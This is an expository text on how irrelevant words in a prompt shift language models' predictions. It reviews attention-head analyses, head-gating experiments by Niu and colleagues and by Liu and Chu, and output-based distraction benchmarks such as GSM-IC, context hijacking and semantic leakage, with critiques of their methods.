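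A token often receives a large attention weight but has little effect on the output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) showed that BERT gives large weights to its separator tokens, which contribute little because their value vectors are small.

### A head that lowers the score of what it attends to

The third case also occurs in real models. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one head in GPT-2 small, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero). It is one of the two heads that Zhang and Nanda found to lower the correct answer's score. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a repeat of "love". The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

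McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of this mechanism in the model's parameters. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head attends most strongly to a token when the model is already predicting that token. For 84.70%, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. On ordinary web text, when the head gave a token a large weight, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. They estimate that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

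When a head like this attends more to the distractor, it may be reducing entrainment. The more strongly earlier layers predict "Promotion", the more the head attends to that token and the more it lowers the token's logit. Across prompts, the head's attention would then rise with the distractor's logit, even though the head pushes that logit down. A positive correlation between attention and entrainment therefore doesn't show that the head contributes to entrainment.

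The retrieval score has the same weakness. A head that suppresses a token still gets credit for copying it if the model repeats the token anyway, because the head was attending to the token when the model produced it. Wu and colleagues' tests of switching off heads show that the top-scoring heads do help as a group, but the score alone doesn't show this.

### Influence that the final position's weights miss

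A context token can influence the output even if the final position gives it little attention weight, because it can change the representations of the query's words, which the final position then attends to. *Back to the Question* (2026) tested this with distracting images. Blocking attention from the final position to the distractor corrected only 3% of the errors the distractor had caused. Blocking attention from the text tokens to the distractor in layers 9 to 17 corrected 47%, so looking only at the final position's weights would have missed most of the effect.

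Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues found something similar with irrelevant text in five language models. Some middle-layer heads that read answers from the context largely ignored unrelated sentences, yet the correct token's logit still fell. When they blocked the heads in the middle layers from reading the irrelevant text directly, the logit rose by at most 0.17. When they replaced the same heads' outputs with those from a run without the context, they recovered 41% to 90% of the drop. The irrelevant text must therefore have changed what these heads did with the rest of the prompt.

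A word can also reduce a head's support for the correct answer more directly, without carrying any information about that answer. In the toy example, adding "Promotion" reduces the weight on "Germany" from 0.24 to 0.19 because the weights must add up to 1. If each unit of weight on "Germany" adds 8 to the logit of "Berlin", the head's contribution falls from about 1.9 to 1.5. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues identified a small group of "intrusion heads" that behave somewhat like this. When irrelevant text came before the query, these heads moved some of their attention from the query to that text. Their support for the correct token fell mainly because they contributed less from the query, rather than because the irrelevant text suppressed the answer.

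This could help explain why random words lower the correct token's score, which the tendency of words to recur doesn't explain. But it isn't entrainment, because nearly any added word would have the same effect.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about attention weights before anyone measured contextual entrainment. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, with an attention layer on text classification and question answering. The weights agreed only weakly with other measures of each word's importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed the word. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, so neither set of weights can be the only explanation for that prediction.

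Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each input while keeping the rest of the network fixed. A trained network can't do that, because it computes its attention weights with the same parameters for every input. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to give similar predictions with different attention weights. They used the weights from the original and alternative networks to guide a simpler model. The original weights worked better, so they contained information about the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

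Both sides have a point, and they are partly answering different questions. Attention weights can contain information about which words matter in general and still be an unreliable guide to why a model gave a particular answer. The second question is the important one for entrainment, and it is harder to answer in large transformers because they have hundreds of heads in many layers, and information from one word can reach the final position through many other words.

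### What an attention measure needs beside it

Attention weights are evidence of entrainment only if the distractor's logit also shifts. The experimenter should put another word in the same position, as in the swap test for logits, to control for the weight that any word placed first would attract.

The measurement must also include the sign and size of what the head passes on. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues' intrusion score combines this with attention by multiplying a head's weight on the irrelevant text by the fall in its direct contribution to the correct token, counting rises as zero. A head with a weight of 0.4 whose contribution falls by 0.5 scores 0.2, and a head with the same weight and no fall scores zero. This score measures damage to the right answer. A version for entrainment would instead use the rise in the head's contribution to the distractor, which would exclude both attention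 sinks and copy suppression.

Even this calculation covers only one direct path, and later layers may undo the effect. The experimenter therefore has to intervene and measure whether the distractor's score changes. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues did part of this test by keeping the attention weights fixed and replacing a head's value at one position with the value for another word. The outputs of the copying heads moved toward the new word more than those of control heads did. Since the weights hadn't changed, the shift must have come from the replaced value. Recording the final logits of both words in the same experiment would connect the head's output to entrainment.

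A head that copies the right answer from the context also attends to it and raises its logit, so none of this shows that copying was a mistake. One can test this by putting each of the two sentences about Orsk before the question about Velland. One sentence gives Orsk as the capital of Velland, and the other gives it as the capital of Torria. If the head raises the logit of "Orsk" equally in both cases, it copies the word whether or not the word answers the question.

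## Switching off attention heads to test the cause

The most direct test of whether attention heads cause entrainment is to set their outputs to zero and check whether the distractor's logit still rises. Niu and colleagues ran this test on sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and Liu and Chu ran it in six models using their sentence score.

Both teams found fairly small sets of heads whose removal nearly eliminates the effect they measured. But both had searched specifically for heads whose removal would do this, so how they searched matters a lot.

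### A gate on every head

The simplest approach is to remove heads one at a time. This can miss heads that do the same job, because removing either one changes little while the other still works. Niu and colleagues criticise an earlier study of knowledge conflicts, by Zhuoran Jin and colleagues (2024), for examining heads in isolation. Testing every combination is impossible, since 1,024 heads form 2^1024 sets.

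Niu and colleagues instead attach a gate to each head and use gradient descent, the method that also trains language models, to search for a good combination. The gate m multiplies the head's output before it enters the residual stream, so a value of 1 leaves the head unchanged and a value of 0 removes it.

Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each number would affect the result. This doesn't work for an on-off switch, because a tiny change either leaves the switch where it is or flips it completely. The search gets around this with two tricks.

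The first, called the Gumbel-sigmoid, replaces the fixed switch with a weighted coin toss. Each head has an adjustable number l, and on each training step the computer adds random noise g:

s = σ((l + g) / τ), and m = 1 if s > ½, otherwise 0

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is a constant that Niu and colleagues set to 1. The noise is distributed so that the head stays on with probability σ(l). A head with l = 0 stays on half the time, one with l = 3 about 95% of the time and one with l = −3 about 5% of the time. Because the noise differs from step to step, the search tries many combinations of heads.

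The second trick is the straight-through estimator. The model runs with the hard value of m, 0 or 1, but gradient descent calculates its adjustment as if the gate had been the smooth number s. Suppose a head has l = 0.4 and the noise is −1.0. Then s = σ(−0.6) = 0.35, so the gate is 0 and the head is off for this step. The smooth version has a slope of 0.23 here, which gradient descent uses to determine how much to change l. The slope only approximates the effect of turning the head on or off, but it lets the search adjust all 1,024 gates at once.

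### The signs in the printed loss

A loss is a formula that gradient descent makes as small as possible. Niu and colleagues want to widen the margin between the correct token and the distractor while removing few heads, and they print this loss:

L = logit(correct) − logit(distractor) + λ · (average of σ(l) over all heads)

As printed, minimising it would do the opposite of both. The first part is the margin itself, so making it small would favour the distractor. The second part is the average probability of keeping a head, so making it small would remove more heads. Reading the gate as marking removed heads would fix only one of the two problems:

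| Reading | Margin | Number of heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise, gate marks kept heads (as printed) | narrows | rises |
| Minimise, gate marks removed heads | narrows | falls |
| Maximise, gate marks removed heads | widens | rises |
| Maximise, gate marks kept heads | widens | falls |

Only the last reading fits the stated aim, and it also fits the results, in which the margin widens. The formula in the ACL conference proceedings has the same form. The later version of the paper lists two corrections to the proceedings, including one to the order of the same two logits in a results table, but it doesn't correct the loss. The error is probably only in the notation. To match the stated aim, a reimplementation would need to minimise the negative of the margin plus λ times the average of 1 − σ(l), with the second term as Liu and Chu write it.

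The second part is also very weak. With λ = 1, as in the experiments, removing one head with certainty adds about 0.001 logits to the loss, and removing all 1,024 would add 1. The limit on the number of heads must come mainly from a later step, in which Niu and colleagues choose from 500 rounds of training the one with the highest sum of the margin and 0.1 times the number of heads. This favours removing few heads only if "number of heads" means heads kept, in which case each removed head lowers the sum by 0.1 logits, about 100 times its effect on the loss.

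### Countries and capitals

For the relation between countries and capitals, the search selected 36 of the 1,024 heads, or 3.5%. Niu and colleagues trained the gates on 80% of the data for each relation, kept 10% for development and report results on the last 10%:

| | All heads on, no context | All heads on, with context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
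| Correct token's logit | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Distractor's logit | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Margin | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Distractor's average rank | 1,756.7 | 37.5 | 1,707.3 | 1,289.6 |

The context raises the distractor's logit by 4.24 with all heads on but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off, so about 97% of the logit shift disappears. The distractor's rank recovers less completely, falling from an average of 37.5 to 1,289.6, about 73% of the way back to its rank without context. A few prompts with very low-ranked distractors can dominate an average rank, so the logit is the better guide.

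The test set may cover very few countries. The relation has only 24 facts, so if Niu and colleagues set aside a tenth of the facts for testing, rather than a tenth of the finished prompts, all the test questions are about two or three countries. The correct token's average logit without context is also about 1.1 higher in the test set than in the relation as a whole, which would be surprising in a large random sample. The p-value they report (below 10⁻⁵³) is therefore little evidence of how the result would carry over to other countries.

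### More than undoing the pull

The search set the gates mainly to widen the margin, and it had no rule for stopping once it had undone the effect of the context. The final margin of 13.20 is larger than the 10.76 the model had with no context.

That comparison slightly overstates the excess, because the context also raises the correct token's score, by 1.17 logits. If removing the heads had only cancelled the distractor's rise, the margin would have been 20.68 − 8.75 = 11.93. The actual margin is 1.27 higher, because the distractor ends up 0.74 below its score without context and the correct token ends up 0.53 above its score with context.

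The results without context support the same conclusion. Removing the heads lowers the distractor's logit from 8.75 to 7.87 even when the prompt doesn't contain the distractor. Entrainment can't explain that difference, so the heads must also do something else that favours the names of other capitals.

In Niu and colleagues' main example, the heads also seem to pass on answers that the context suggests but doesn't contain, which isn't entrainment. The prompt says "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and then asks for the capital of Nigeria. The model ranks "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth, and with the heads off they drop to 53rd and 68th. The margin of the correct token "Abu" over "Moscow" grows from 2.00 to 7.79, and its margin over "Berlin" grows even more, from 0.86 to 7.54. "Berlin" never appears in the prompt, so the model presumably associates it with "the capital city of Germany".

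An experimenter could replace the heads' outputs with those from a run on the query alone, as Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues did, instead of setting them to zero. This would avoid some of these side effects because it would remove only what the context had changed in each head. The model's scores without context would stay the same, so the gates could no longer widen the margin by lowering the distractor's starting score.

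### Fifteen relations

Niu and colleagues repeated the search separately for 15 relations, and it selected between 30 heads (2.9%, for the languages of countries) and 110 (10.7%, for the companies behind products). They also tested the 36 capital heads on the other 14 relations. The table gives the margin under each condition for some of these relations and the average over all 14.

| Relation | Heads selected | No context | With context | Own heads off, with context | Capital heads off, with context |
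|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 33 | 10.73 | 8.68 | 13.35 | 13.27 |
| Country's language | 30 | 6.50 | 6.20 | 8.95 | 8.28 |
| Fruit's outside colour | 80 | 3.10 | 2.14 | 13.82 | 7.45 |
| Tool for a task | 66 | 9.17 | 4.70 | 12.31 | 6.53 |
| Company behind a product | 110 | 9.16 | 3.62 | 16.47 | 7.42 |
| Average of 14 relations | 60 | 7.42 | 4.01 | 11.80 | 7.75 |

(The no-context figures cover the whole relation and the others only the test set, so small differences between them mean little.)

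For all 15 relations, the margin with the relation's own attention heads switched off is larger than the margin without context. For 14 of them, it is also larger than expected if switching off the heads had removed only the distractor's rise.

Fruit colours are the clearest case. A related context raises the logit of a wrong outside colour by only 0.58 on average, so there is little entrainment to remove, yet switching off 80 heads widens the margin by 11.68 logits. Almost all of that increase must come from something other than removing entrainment, perhaps from switching off heads that promote several colours for the same fruit.

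The capital heads are a fairer test on the other relations, because the search couldn't adapt them to those facts. Removing them widens the average margin from 4.01 to 7.75, close to the 7.42 that the models have without context. This looks much more like undoing a general effect of context, but the results vary widely between relations. Removing the capital heads recovers less than half of the lost margin for tools, while for the outside colours of fruit it still overshoots the no-context margin by more than 4 logits.

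### Effects on other tasks

If these heads caused only entrainment, switching them off would not harm other tasks. Niu and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by switching off the 36 capital heads, and they describe the effect on other tasks as small to negligible. The tasks included two-digit addition, along with spelling correction and translation into French after one, two or five examples. On these tasks, the share of items with the correct answer among the model's top three tokens fell by at most 3 points. On ten subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the average score fell from 56.3% to 55.5%. The virology score fell by 4.9 points, and the US history score rose by 2.5.

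The results for factual questions without context are more mixed. When an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens, accuracy on the continents of landmarks fell from 97% to 83%, and no other accuracy fell by more than 4 points. When only the model's first choice counted, accuracy on the countries of landmarks fell from 72.0% to 54.5%, while accuracy on the languages of countries rose from 37.0% to 60.3%.

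Niu and colleagues set aside first-choice accuracy because some questions have several right answers. This is reasonable for questions about the colour of apples but less so for questions about landmarks, most of which are in only one country. First-choice accuracy falls by an average of just 1 point across the 15 relations, but the changes in individual relations suggest that the heads also take part in recalling facts.

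The top-three figures for these relations are hard to trust. With the heads off, they match the top-ten figures in all 15 relations, which would mean no correct answer ranked between fourth and tenth. The two figures differ by as much as 44 points when the heads are on. One column may have been copied into the other by mistake.

These tests also cover only the capital heads, one of the smallest sets. Removing the 110 heads selected for products could do much more damage.

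None of the tasks checks whether the model can still take an answer from the prompt. The examples in a translation prompt show the model what to do, but they don't contain the translation it must produce. The earlier test with invented countries would check this. With the heads off, the model should still answer "Orsk" after reading that Orsk is the capital of Velland.

### A search that also protects the model

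Liu and Chu use the same kind of gates, but their loss has three parts, which they minimise together:

L = softplus(C − R) + α · KL + λ · (average of 1 − σ(l) over all heads)

C is the average log-probability per token of the context sentence as a response, and R is the same average for the answer the model gave without context. Both are measured with the context in the prompt. The contexts are true statements about another subject.

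The function softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(x)) is large when the context sentence is the more likely response and approaches zero as the model's own answer becomes much more likely. The pressure to change the gates fades gradually as C falls below R, rather than stopping there as Liu and Chu say. It is half its maximum when C equals R, 12% when C is 2 lower and under 1% when C is 5 lower. This is still much better than a loss that rewards every further increase in the margin equally.

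The KL term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, like the one in the persuasion score. It compares the model's next-token probabilities without context before and after the gates remove heads, and penalises the search for changing them. Niu and colleagues' loss has no such term, which may be why their gates could lower the distractor's score even without context.

Liu and Chu trained a separate set of gates for each of 16 relations in each model. They called a head "shared" if at least 8 of the 16 sets removed it. Shared heads make up 2% to 4% of a model's heads. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads and averaged entrainment over ten random draws. The table shows averages over the six models, with changes in accuracy in percentage points.

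| Heads off | Sentence-level entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random | 2.01 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Shared | 1.11 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Relation-specific | 0.05 | −6.8 | +1.4 |

The random control is strong evidence that the choice of heads matters. Removing randomly chosen heads barely changes entrainment, while removing the same number of shared heads cuts it by 45%. Niu and colleagues report no such control.

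But the random sets are a size-matched control only for the shared heads. The relation-specific sets, which may be larger, have no control of their own. A stricter control would use heads that affect the output about as strongly as the selected ones, since many randomly chosen heads probably do little on these prompts.

### Less entrainment, but only slightly better answers

Context lowers average accuracy by 16.8 points, from 77.5% to 60.7%. If entrainment caused this loss, removing it should restore most of the lost accuracy. Relation-specific gates eliminate nearly all the entrainment but recover only 1.4 points. Switching off the shared heads removes less than half of the entrainment and recovers 3.8 points.

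Part of the reason is that removing heads also damages the model. With the relation-specific heads off, accuracy without context is 6.8 points lower, which leaves less to recover. The gap between accuracy with and without context shrinks from 16.8 points to 8.6, but it doesn't close even when the context sentence is barely more likely than it would be without context.

The base version of Gemma-2-9B accounts for much of the remaining gap. Removing its relation-specific heads cuts entrainment from 2.42 to 0.56, but accuracy with context rises only from 7.8% to 9.5%. Removing random heads raises accuracy slightly more, to 10.4%. So sentence-level entrainment is very unlikely to be the main reason this model's accuracy collapses after a true statement. This fits the earlier suggestion that the model stops answering the question. In the other five models, relation-specific gates shrink the average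 gap from 9.5 points to about 4.3.

Liu and Chu conclude that switching off the shared heads doesn't hurt performance. This fairly describes the instruction-tuned models, but the base version of Gemma loses 8.7 points of accuracy without context. Removing the shared heads also appears to reduce accuracy less than removing random ones, with average losses of 2.3 and 4.1 points. Most of that difference comes from the base version of Mistral-7B, which loses 11.9 points when random heads are removed. Excluding that model, the average losses are about 2.2 points for shared heads and 2.5 for random ones.

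### Five more runs for the same relation

The search involves chance, so it can select different heads each time. Niu and colleagues ran it five more times for countries and capitals, and it selected 96, 60, 89, 70 and 92 heads. All five sets are much larger than the set of 36 heads in their main result, and they don't explain the difference.

They compare each run's set of heads by Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no heads in common. The ten pairs of runs have overlaps from 0.32 to 0.55, averaging 0.43. Random sets of these sizes would overlap by about 0.03 to 0.05.

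The first two runs, for example, selected 96 and 60 heads and share 43 of them, an overlap of 0.38. By chance, they would share about 6. Another 53 heads appear only in the first set and 17 only in the second. Niu and colleagues call this "a high degree of stability". The search does find some of the same heads repeatedly, but in most pairs of runs, more than half of the heads selected by either run were selected by only one.

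They suggest that backup circuits explain the differences. Earlier studies had found that when researchers remove some components of a language model, others can take over their function, which Thomas McGrath and colleagues named the "hydra effect" in 2023. If two groups of heads can both promote a distractor, different runs might disable entrainment in different ways.

Imperfect overlap isn't enough to show this effect, though Niu and colleagues say they reproduce it. The search may have removed some heads that don't matter. The loss adds a penalty of only about 0.001 logits for each removed head, so there is little pressure to switch an irrelevant head back on.

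Two further experiments could separate these explanations. The first would switch the heads in one set back on, one at a time, to identify those that make no difference. The second would switch off the heads selected in one run and check whether heads selected only in another run then contribute more to the distractor's logit. An increase would suggest that these are backup heads rather than heads the search switched off by accident. It would also help to know how much switching off each of the five sets reduces entrainment, which Niu and colleagues don't report.

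### Shared or specific to a task

Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment heads are specific to a task or relation, because the search selected different heads, and different numbers of heads, for each relation. Liu and Chu found heads that generalise across many relations, and claim to be the first to identify such heads.

The differences between relations that Niu and colleagues rely on are hard to interpret because repeated searches on a single relation also disagree. For capitals alone, the number of selected heads ranges from 36 to 96, and the numbers for 12 of the 15 relations fall within that range. Heads are specific to a relation only if sets from different relations overlap less than sets from repeated searches on the same relation, and Niu and colleagues don't report the overlaps between relations.

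Their own results also show a good deal of sharing between relations. On the other 14 relations, removing the capital heads widens the margin by 3.74 on average, about half the 7.79 from removing each relation's own heads, although there are usually fewer capital heads. The proportion is 98% for the largest cities of countries but only 24% for tools. Switching off Liu and Chu's shared heads likewise removes a little under half of the sentence-level entrainment. The two studies use different measures, but both results suggest a common core of heads plus others that matter more for particular relations.

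It is unclear how general that core is. Nine of the 16 relations involve places, such as cities, countries and continents, so a head that mattered only for geography could meet Liu and Chu's threshold of 8. They also selected and tested the shared heads on the same 16 relations. A better test would select heads using only the relations about places, then switch them off for questions about fruit, tools and jobs.

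### Entrainment heads or induction heads

The selected heads may also be induction heads, at least in part. Liu and Chu's sentence score includes induction copying, so their search would tend to select induction heads. Niu and colleagues measure only the next token, but their capital test must have used contexts about other capitals, which often repeat the query's wording. The distractors in that test start with an average logit of 8.75, while distractors from irrelevant contexts start near 3.7 for this relation.

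Neither team compares its selected heads with a list of the model's induction heads. They also don't report what happens to a random word's logit when the heads are off, although the rise in random words' logits is the main reason to treat entrainment as separate from induction copying. An experimenter could put "Promotion" before the question about Nigeria, switch off the 36 capital heads and measure the word's logit again. If it still gained about 5 logits, as random words do on average before questions about capitals in the unmodified model, these heads would not be the source of the general pull toward words in the prompt.

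## Measuring the pull in generated text

Reading logits and switching off heads both require access to a model's internals. With most commercial models, an outsider can only send a prompt and read the reply.

Some providers also return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens, but not for every model or setting. According to a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, have returned none since o1-preview. However, in a test reported in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.4 returned them for the 20 most likely tokens when reasoning was turned off, although the same request to GPT-5.4-mini failed. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got an empty list from both models after requiring answers in a fixed format. According to OpenAI's documentation, the available reasoning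 settings depend on the model, so some models may offer no way to turn reasoning off. On Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin described a similar obstacle with Gemini 2.0 Flash in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, at least through the interface that imitates OpenAI's. These are users' reports about particular models, and providers can change access at any time, so experimenters have to check each model.

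Even 20 log-probabilities are often too few to measure a logit shift, because distractors can rank far below the top 20 without context, as those for questions about capitals did in Llama-3.1-8B. If the distractor is missing from the no-context list, its exact shift can't be calculated. If it enters the list once the context is added, though, its gain has a lower limit. For example, if its log-probability is then −5.3 and the 20th token in the no-context list had −7.0, the distractor started at −7.0 or lower, so it gained at least 1.7.

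The alternative is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) sampled 20 answers per question with irrelevant text and 20 without. That is enough to detect a large change in how often a model is right. But if a distractor's probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of sets of 20 answers would contain it.

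Generated text therefore can't replace logits as a measure of small pulls, but it does show whether irrelevant text changes the answer. A token's score often rises without affecting it. Most measures based on generated text record distraction, meaning a change in performance, and they differ in how well they can trace an error to a particular word.

### Accuracy lost to one irrelevant sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built an influential early test called GSM-IC. They took 100 grade-school maths problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and inserted one irrelevant sentence before the question, such as a neighbour's shoe size. The sentences vary in topic, in whether they mention someone connected to the people in the problem, and in the size of their numbers. This produced 58,052 modified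 problems, of which Shi and colleagues used 4,000. They define three scores:

micro accuracy = modified problems solved / all modified problems

macro accuracy = original problems solved in every modified version / all original problems

normalised accuracy = accuracy on modified problems / accuracy on original problems

For example, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the modified ones with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt demonstrates step-by-step reasoning. It lost 22.6 points, and its normalised accuracy was 72.4 / 95.0 = 76.2%. The table compares chain-of-thought prompting with least-to-most prompting, which breaks a problem into smaller questions. "Vote" means taking the most common of 20 sampled answers.

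| Method | Original | Micro | Normalised | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 76.2 | 6.0 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 82.4 | 18.0 |
| Chain of thought, vote | 96.0 | 88.1 | 91.8 | 30.0 |
| Least-to-most, vote | 99.0 | 93.4 | 94.3 | 45.0 |

Macro accuracy looks alarmingly low partly because it requires a method to solve every version of a problem. The 4,000 test problems include about 40 versions of each original. A method that solved each version 99% of the time, with independent errors, would solve all 40 only about 67% of the time. Macro scores are therefore not comparable between datasets with different numbers of versions.

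For both prompting methods, at least one of the 20 sampled answers was correct for 99.7% of problems. The irrelevant sentence therefore seems to have affected how often the model solved a problem more than whether it could solve it.

A drop in accuracy from the original problem shows only that adding a sentence did harm, because the original has no added sentence. Comparing two kinds of added sentence is more informative. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy was 80.7% after off-topic sentences and 63.1% after on-topic ones. So 17.6 of the 31.9 points lost with on-topic sentences depend on the kind of sentence, not just its presence.

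Tracing an error to a particular number is harder. In one problem, Maria buys bars of soap that cost $8 and last two months, and the irrelevant sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. A year's soap costs 8 × 12 / 2 = $48. Three prompting methods, one of which has the model write a short program, gave three wrong answers:

| Method | Calculation | Answer | Uses the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
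| Chain of thought | 8 × 12 | $96 | No |
| Least-to-most | 8 × 10 × 12 | $960 | Yes |
| Program | 8 × 2 × 12 | $192 | No |

None of the answers is "10", and only the working shows that one of them was calculated from it. An experimenter who can't see the working could test for this by changing the 10 to a 7. The answer that used the stray number would become 8 × 7 × 12 = $672, while the other two would probably stay the same. GSM-IC already varies the numbers in its irrelevant sentences, so it has much of the material this test needs.

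A successor, GSM-DC, gives more control over the distractors. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate each problem from a graph of its reasoning steps and insert distractors at chosen points. They found that irrelevant context affects both which steps a model takes and whether it does the arithmetic correctly. The arithmetic errors need not involve a number from the distractor.

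### Repeating a sentence until the answer flips

In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) tested how much repetition it takes to make a model get a fact wrong. GPT-2 correctly completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but it answers "Chicago" after one sentence saying that the tower is *not* in Chicago. In their example for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the same error appears after eight copies of that sentence.

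They call this context hijacking. The added sentence is true, so a false claim in the prompt can't explain the answer "Chicago". The sentence is also a negation test like those discussed earlier, in which understanding and copying would lead to different answers.

For a larger test, Jiang and colleagues used 21,919 items from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false answer. They put a sentence such as "Do not think of Guam." before the query up to five times and calculated an efficacy score:

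ES(k) = share of items where p(false answer) > p(true answer) after k copies

The score rose significantly after hijacking, and additional copies raised it further. The score compares probabilities, so it isn't strictly an output-only measure. An experimenter who sees only replies can instead record k*, the smallest number of copies after which the model gives the false answer. Suppose "Paris" starts 7 logits above "Guam" and each copy narrows the gap by 2. After three copies, "Paris" is still ahead by 1. The fourth puts "Guam" ahead by 1, so k* is 4 if no other answer scores higher. Real copies may differ in effect, but k* still reflects both how strong the pull is and how firmly the model favours the right answer.

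Context hijacking can trace an error to a word better than a drop in accuracy can, because the experimenter chooses the false answer in advance. If the model writes "Guam" after reading about Guam and "Fiji" after reading about Fiji, the named place explains the choice. The efficacy score alone doesn't establish this. It includes items where the false answer was already ahead before any copies of the hijacking sentence were added, so experimenters must subtract the starting score. It also counts an item as flipped even when a third answer beats both. Repeating a neutral sentence the same number of times would show how much of the rise comes from extra text.

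Even a well-controlled flip may not be entrainment. Jiang and colleagues found that a related word can flip an answer too, for example "France" when the false answer is "French". The sentence about Chicago also repeats much of the query's wording, which encourages induction copying. "Do not think of Guam" mostly avoids that repetition.

### The distracting effect of a retrieved passage

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Some of them are irrelevant. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how misleading such a passage is by asking the model to answer from the passage or, if the answer isn't there, to write "NO-RESPONSE". For a question q and an irrelevant passage p, the distracting effect is

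DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

Amiraz and colleagues read this probability directly from open models. With a closed model, one could estimate it by sampling. If the model abstains in 12 of 20 runs, the estimated distracting effect is 1 − 12/20 = 0.4.

In one example, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. An irrelevant passage says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The passage has a distracting effect of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Falcon-3-3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II" even when it was also given a passage with the correct answer.

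Amiraz and colleagues argue that the distracting effect is largely a property of the passage, citing a high rank correlation between models. This correlation shows that passages that are more distracting for one model tend to be more distracting for others too. The size of the effect can still differ between models, as it clearly does in this example.

The measure also counts every failure to abstain as distraction, so a model that correctly named the film from memory would still score 1. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score only to compare passages for the same question, where the model's knowledge of the answer is the same.

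To see whether the score predicts errors, they added irrelevant passages to prompts that already contained a relevant one. "Weak" passages had a distracting effect below 0.2 and "hard" ones above 0.8.

| Accuracy (%) | Relevant passage only | With a weak passage | With a hard passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 |
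| Average of seven models | 81.5 | 78.7 | 72.0 |

The weak passage is a rough control for the effect of adding text. If the two kinds of passage cover similar questions, about 6.7 of the 9.4 points lost to a hard passage come from its content and the other 2.7 from having another passage in the prompt.

Among the passages a language model wrote for the test, those that presented a wrong answer as a possibility were the most distracting, and those that discussed a closely related topic without offering an answer were the least. This suggests that a wrong answer does more harm than a related topic. The distracting effect identifies a harmful passage but not the harmful phrase within it. Finding the phrase requires reading the model's answer, or changing the phrase and seeing whether the answer changes with it.

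### Drift toward an irrelevant word's meaning

A model may also write something associated with a word in its prompt without repeating the word. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues call this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). Given "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", GPT-4o wrote "eucalyptus leaves".

To measure leakage, they compare this reply with the reply to a control prompt, "His favorite food is". An embedding model scores how similar each reply is in meaning to the concept "koalas". Each pair of replies then gets a score:

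- 1 if the reply to the test prompt is closer to the concept
- 0 if the reply to the control prompt is closer
- ½ if they are equally close

The leak rate is the average score across all pairs, expressed as a percentage. If the test reply is closer in seven of ten pairs, the control reply is closer in two and one pair is tied, the leak rate is (7 + 0.5) / 10 = 75%. A model with no leakage should score 50%.

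Gonen and colleagues tested 13 models on 109 prompts, and all scored well above 50%. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 70.4% to 85.0%, depending on the embedding method. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study judged the replies of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Their judgments gave a rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% from the automatic methods. The measure therefore seems to detect a real effect but probably overstates it somewhat. It also ignores the size of the difference, so a reply barely closer to "koalas" counts as much as the reply "eucalyptus leaves".

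Gonen and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether leakage is a mistake. A writer who mentions that a man likes koalas and then turns to his favourite food might be setting up a joke. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) therefore attributed the concept to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still had leak rates above 50%, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. Leakage therefore probably doesn't depend on the model building a profile of one person, although a reader might still expect neighbouring sentences to be connected.

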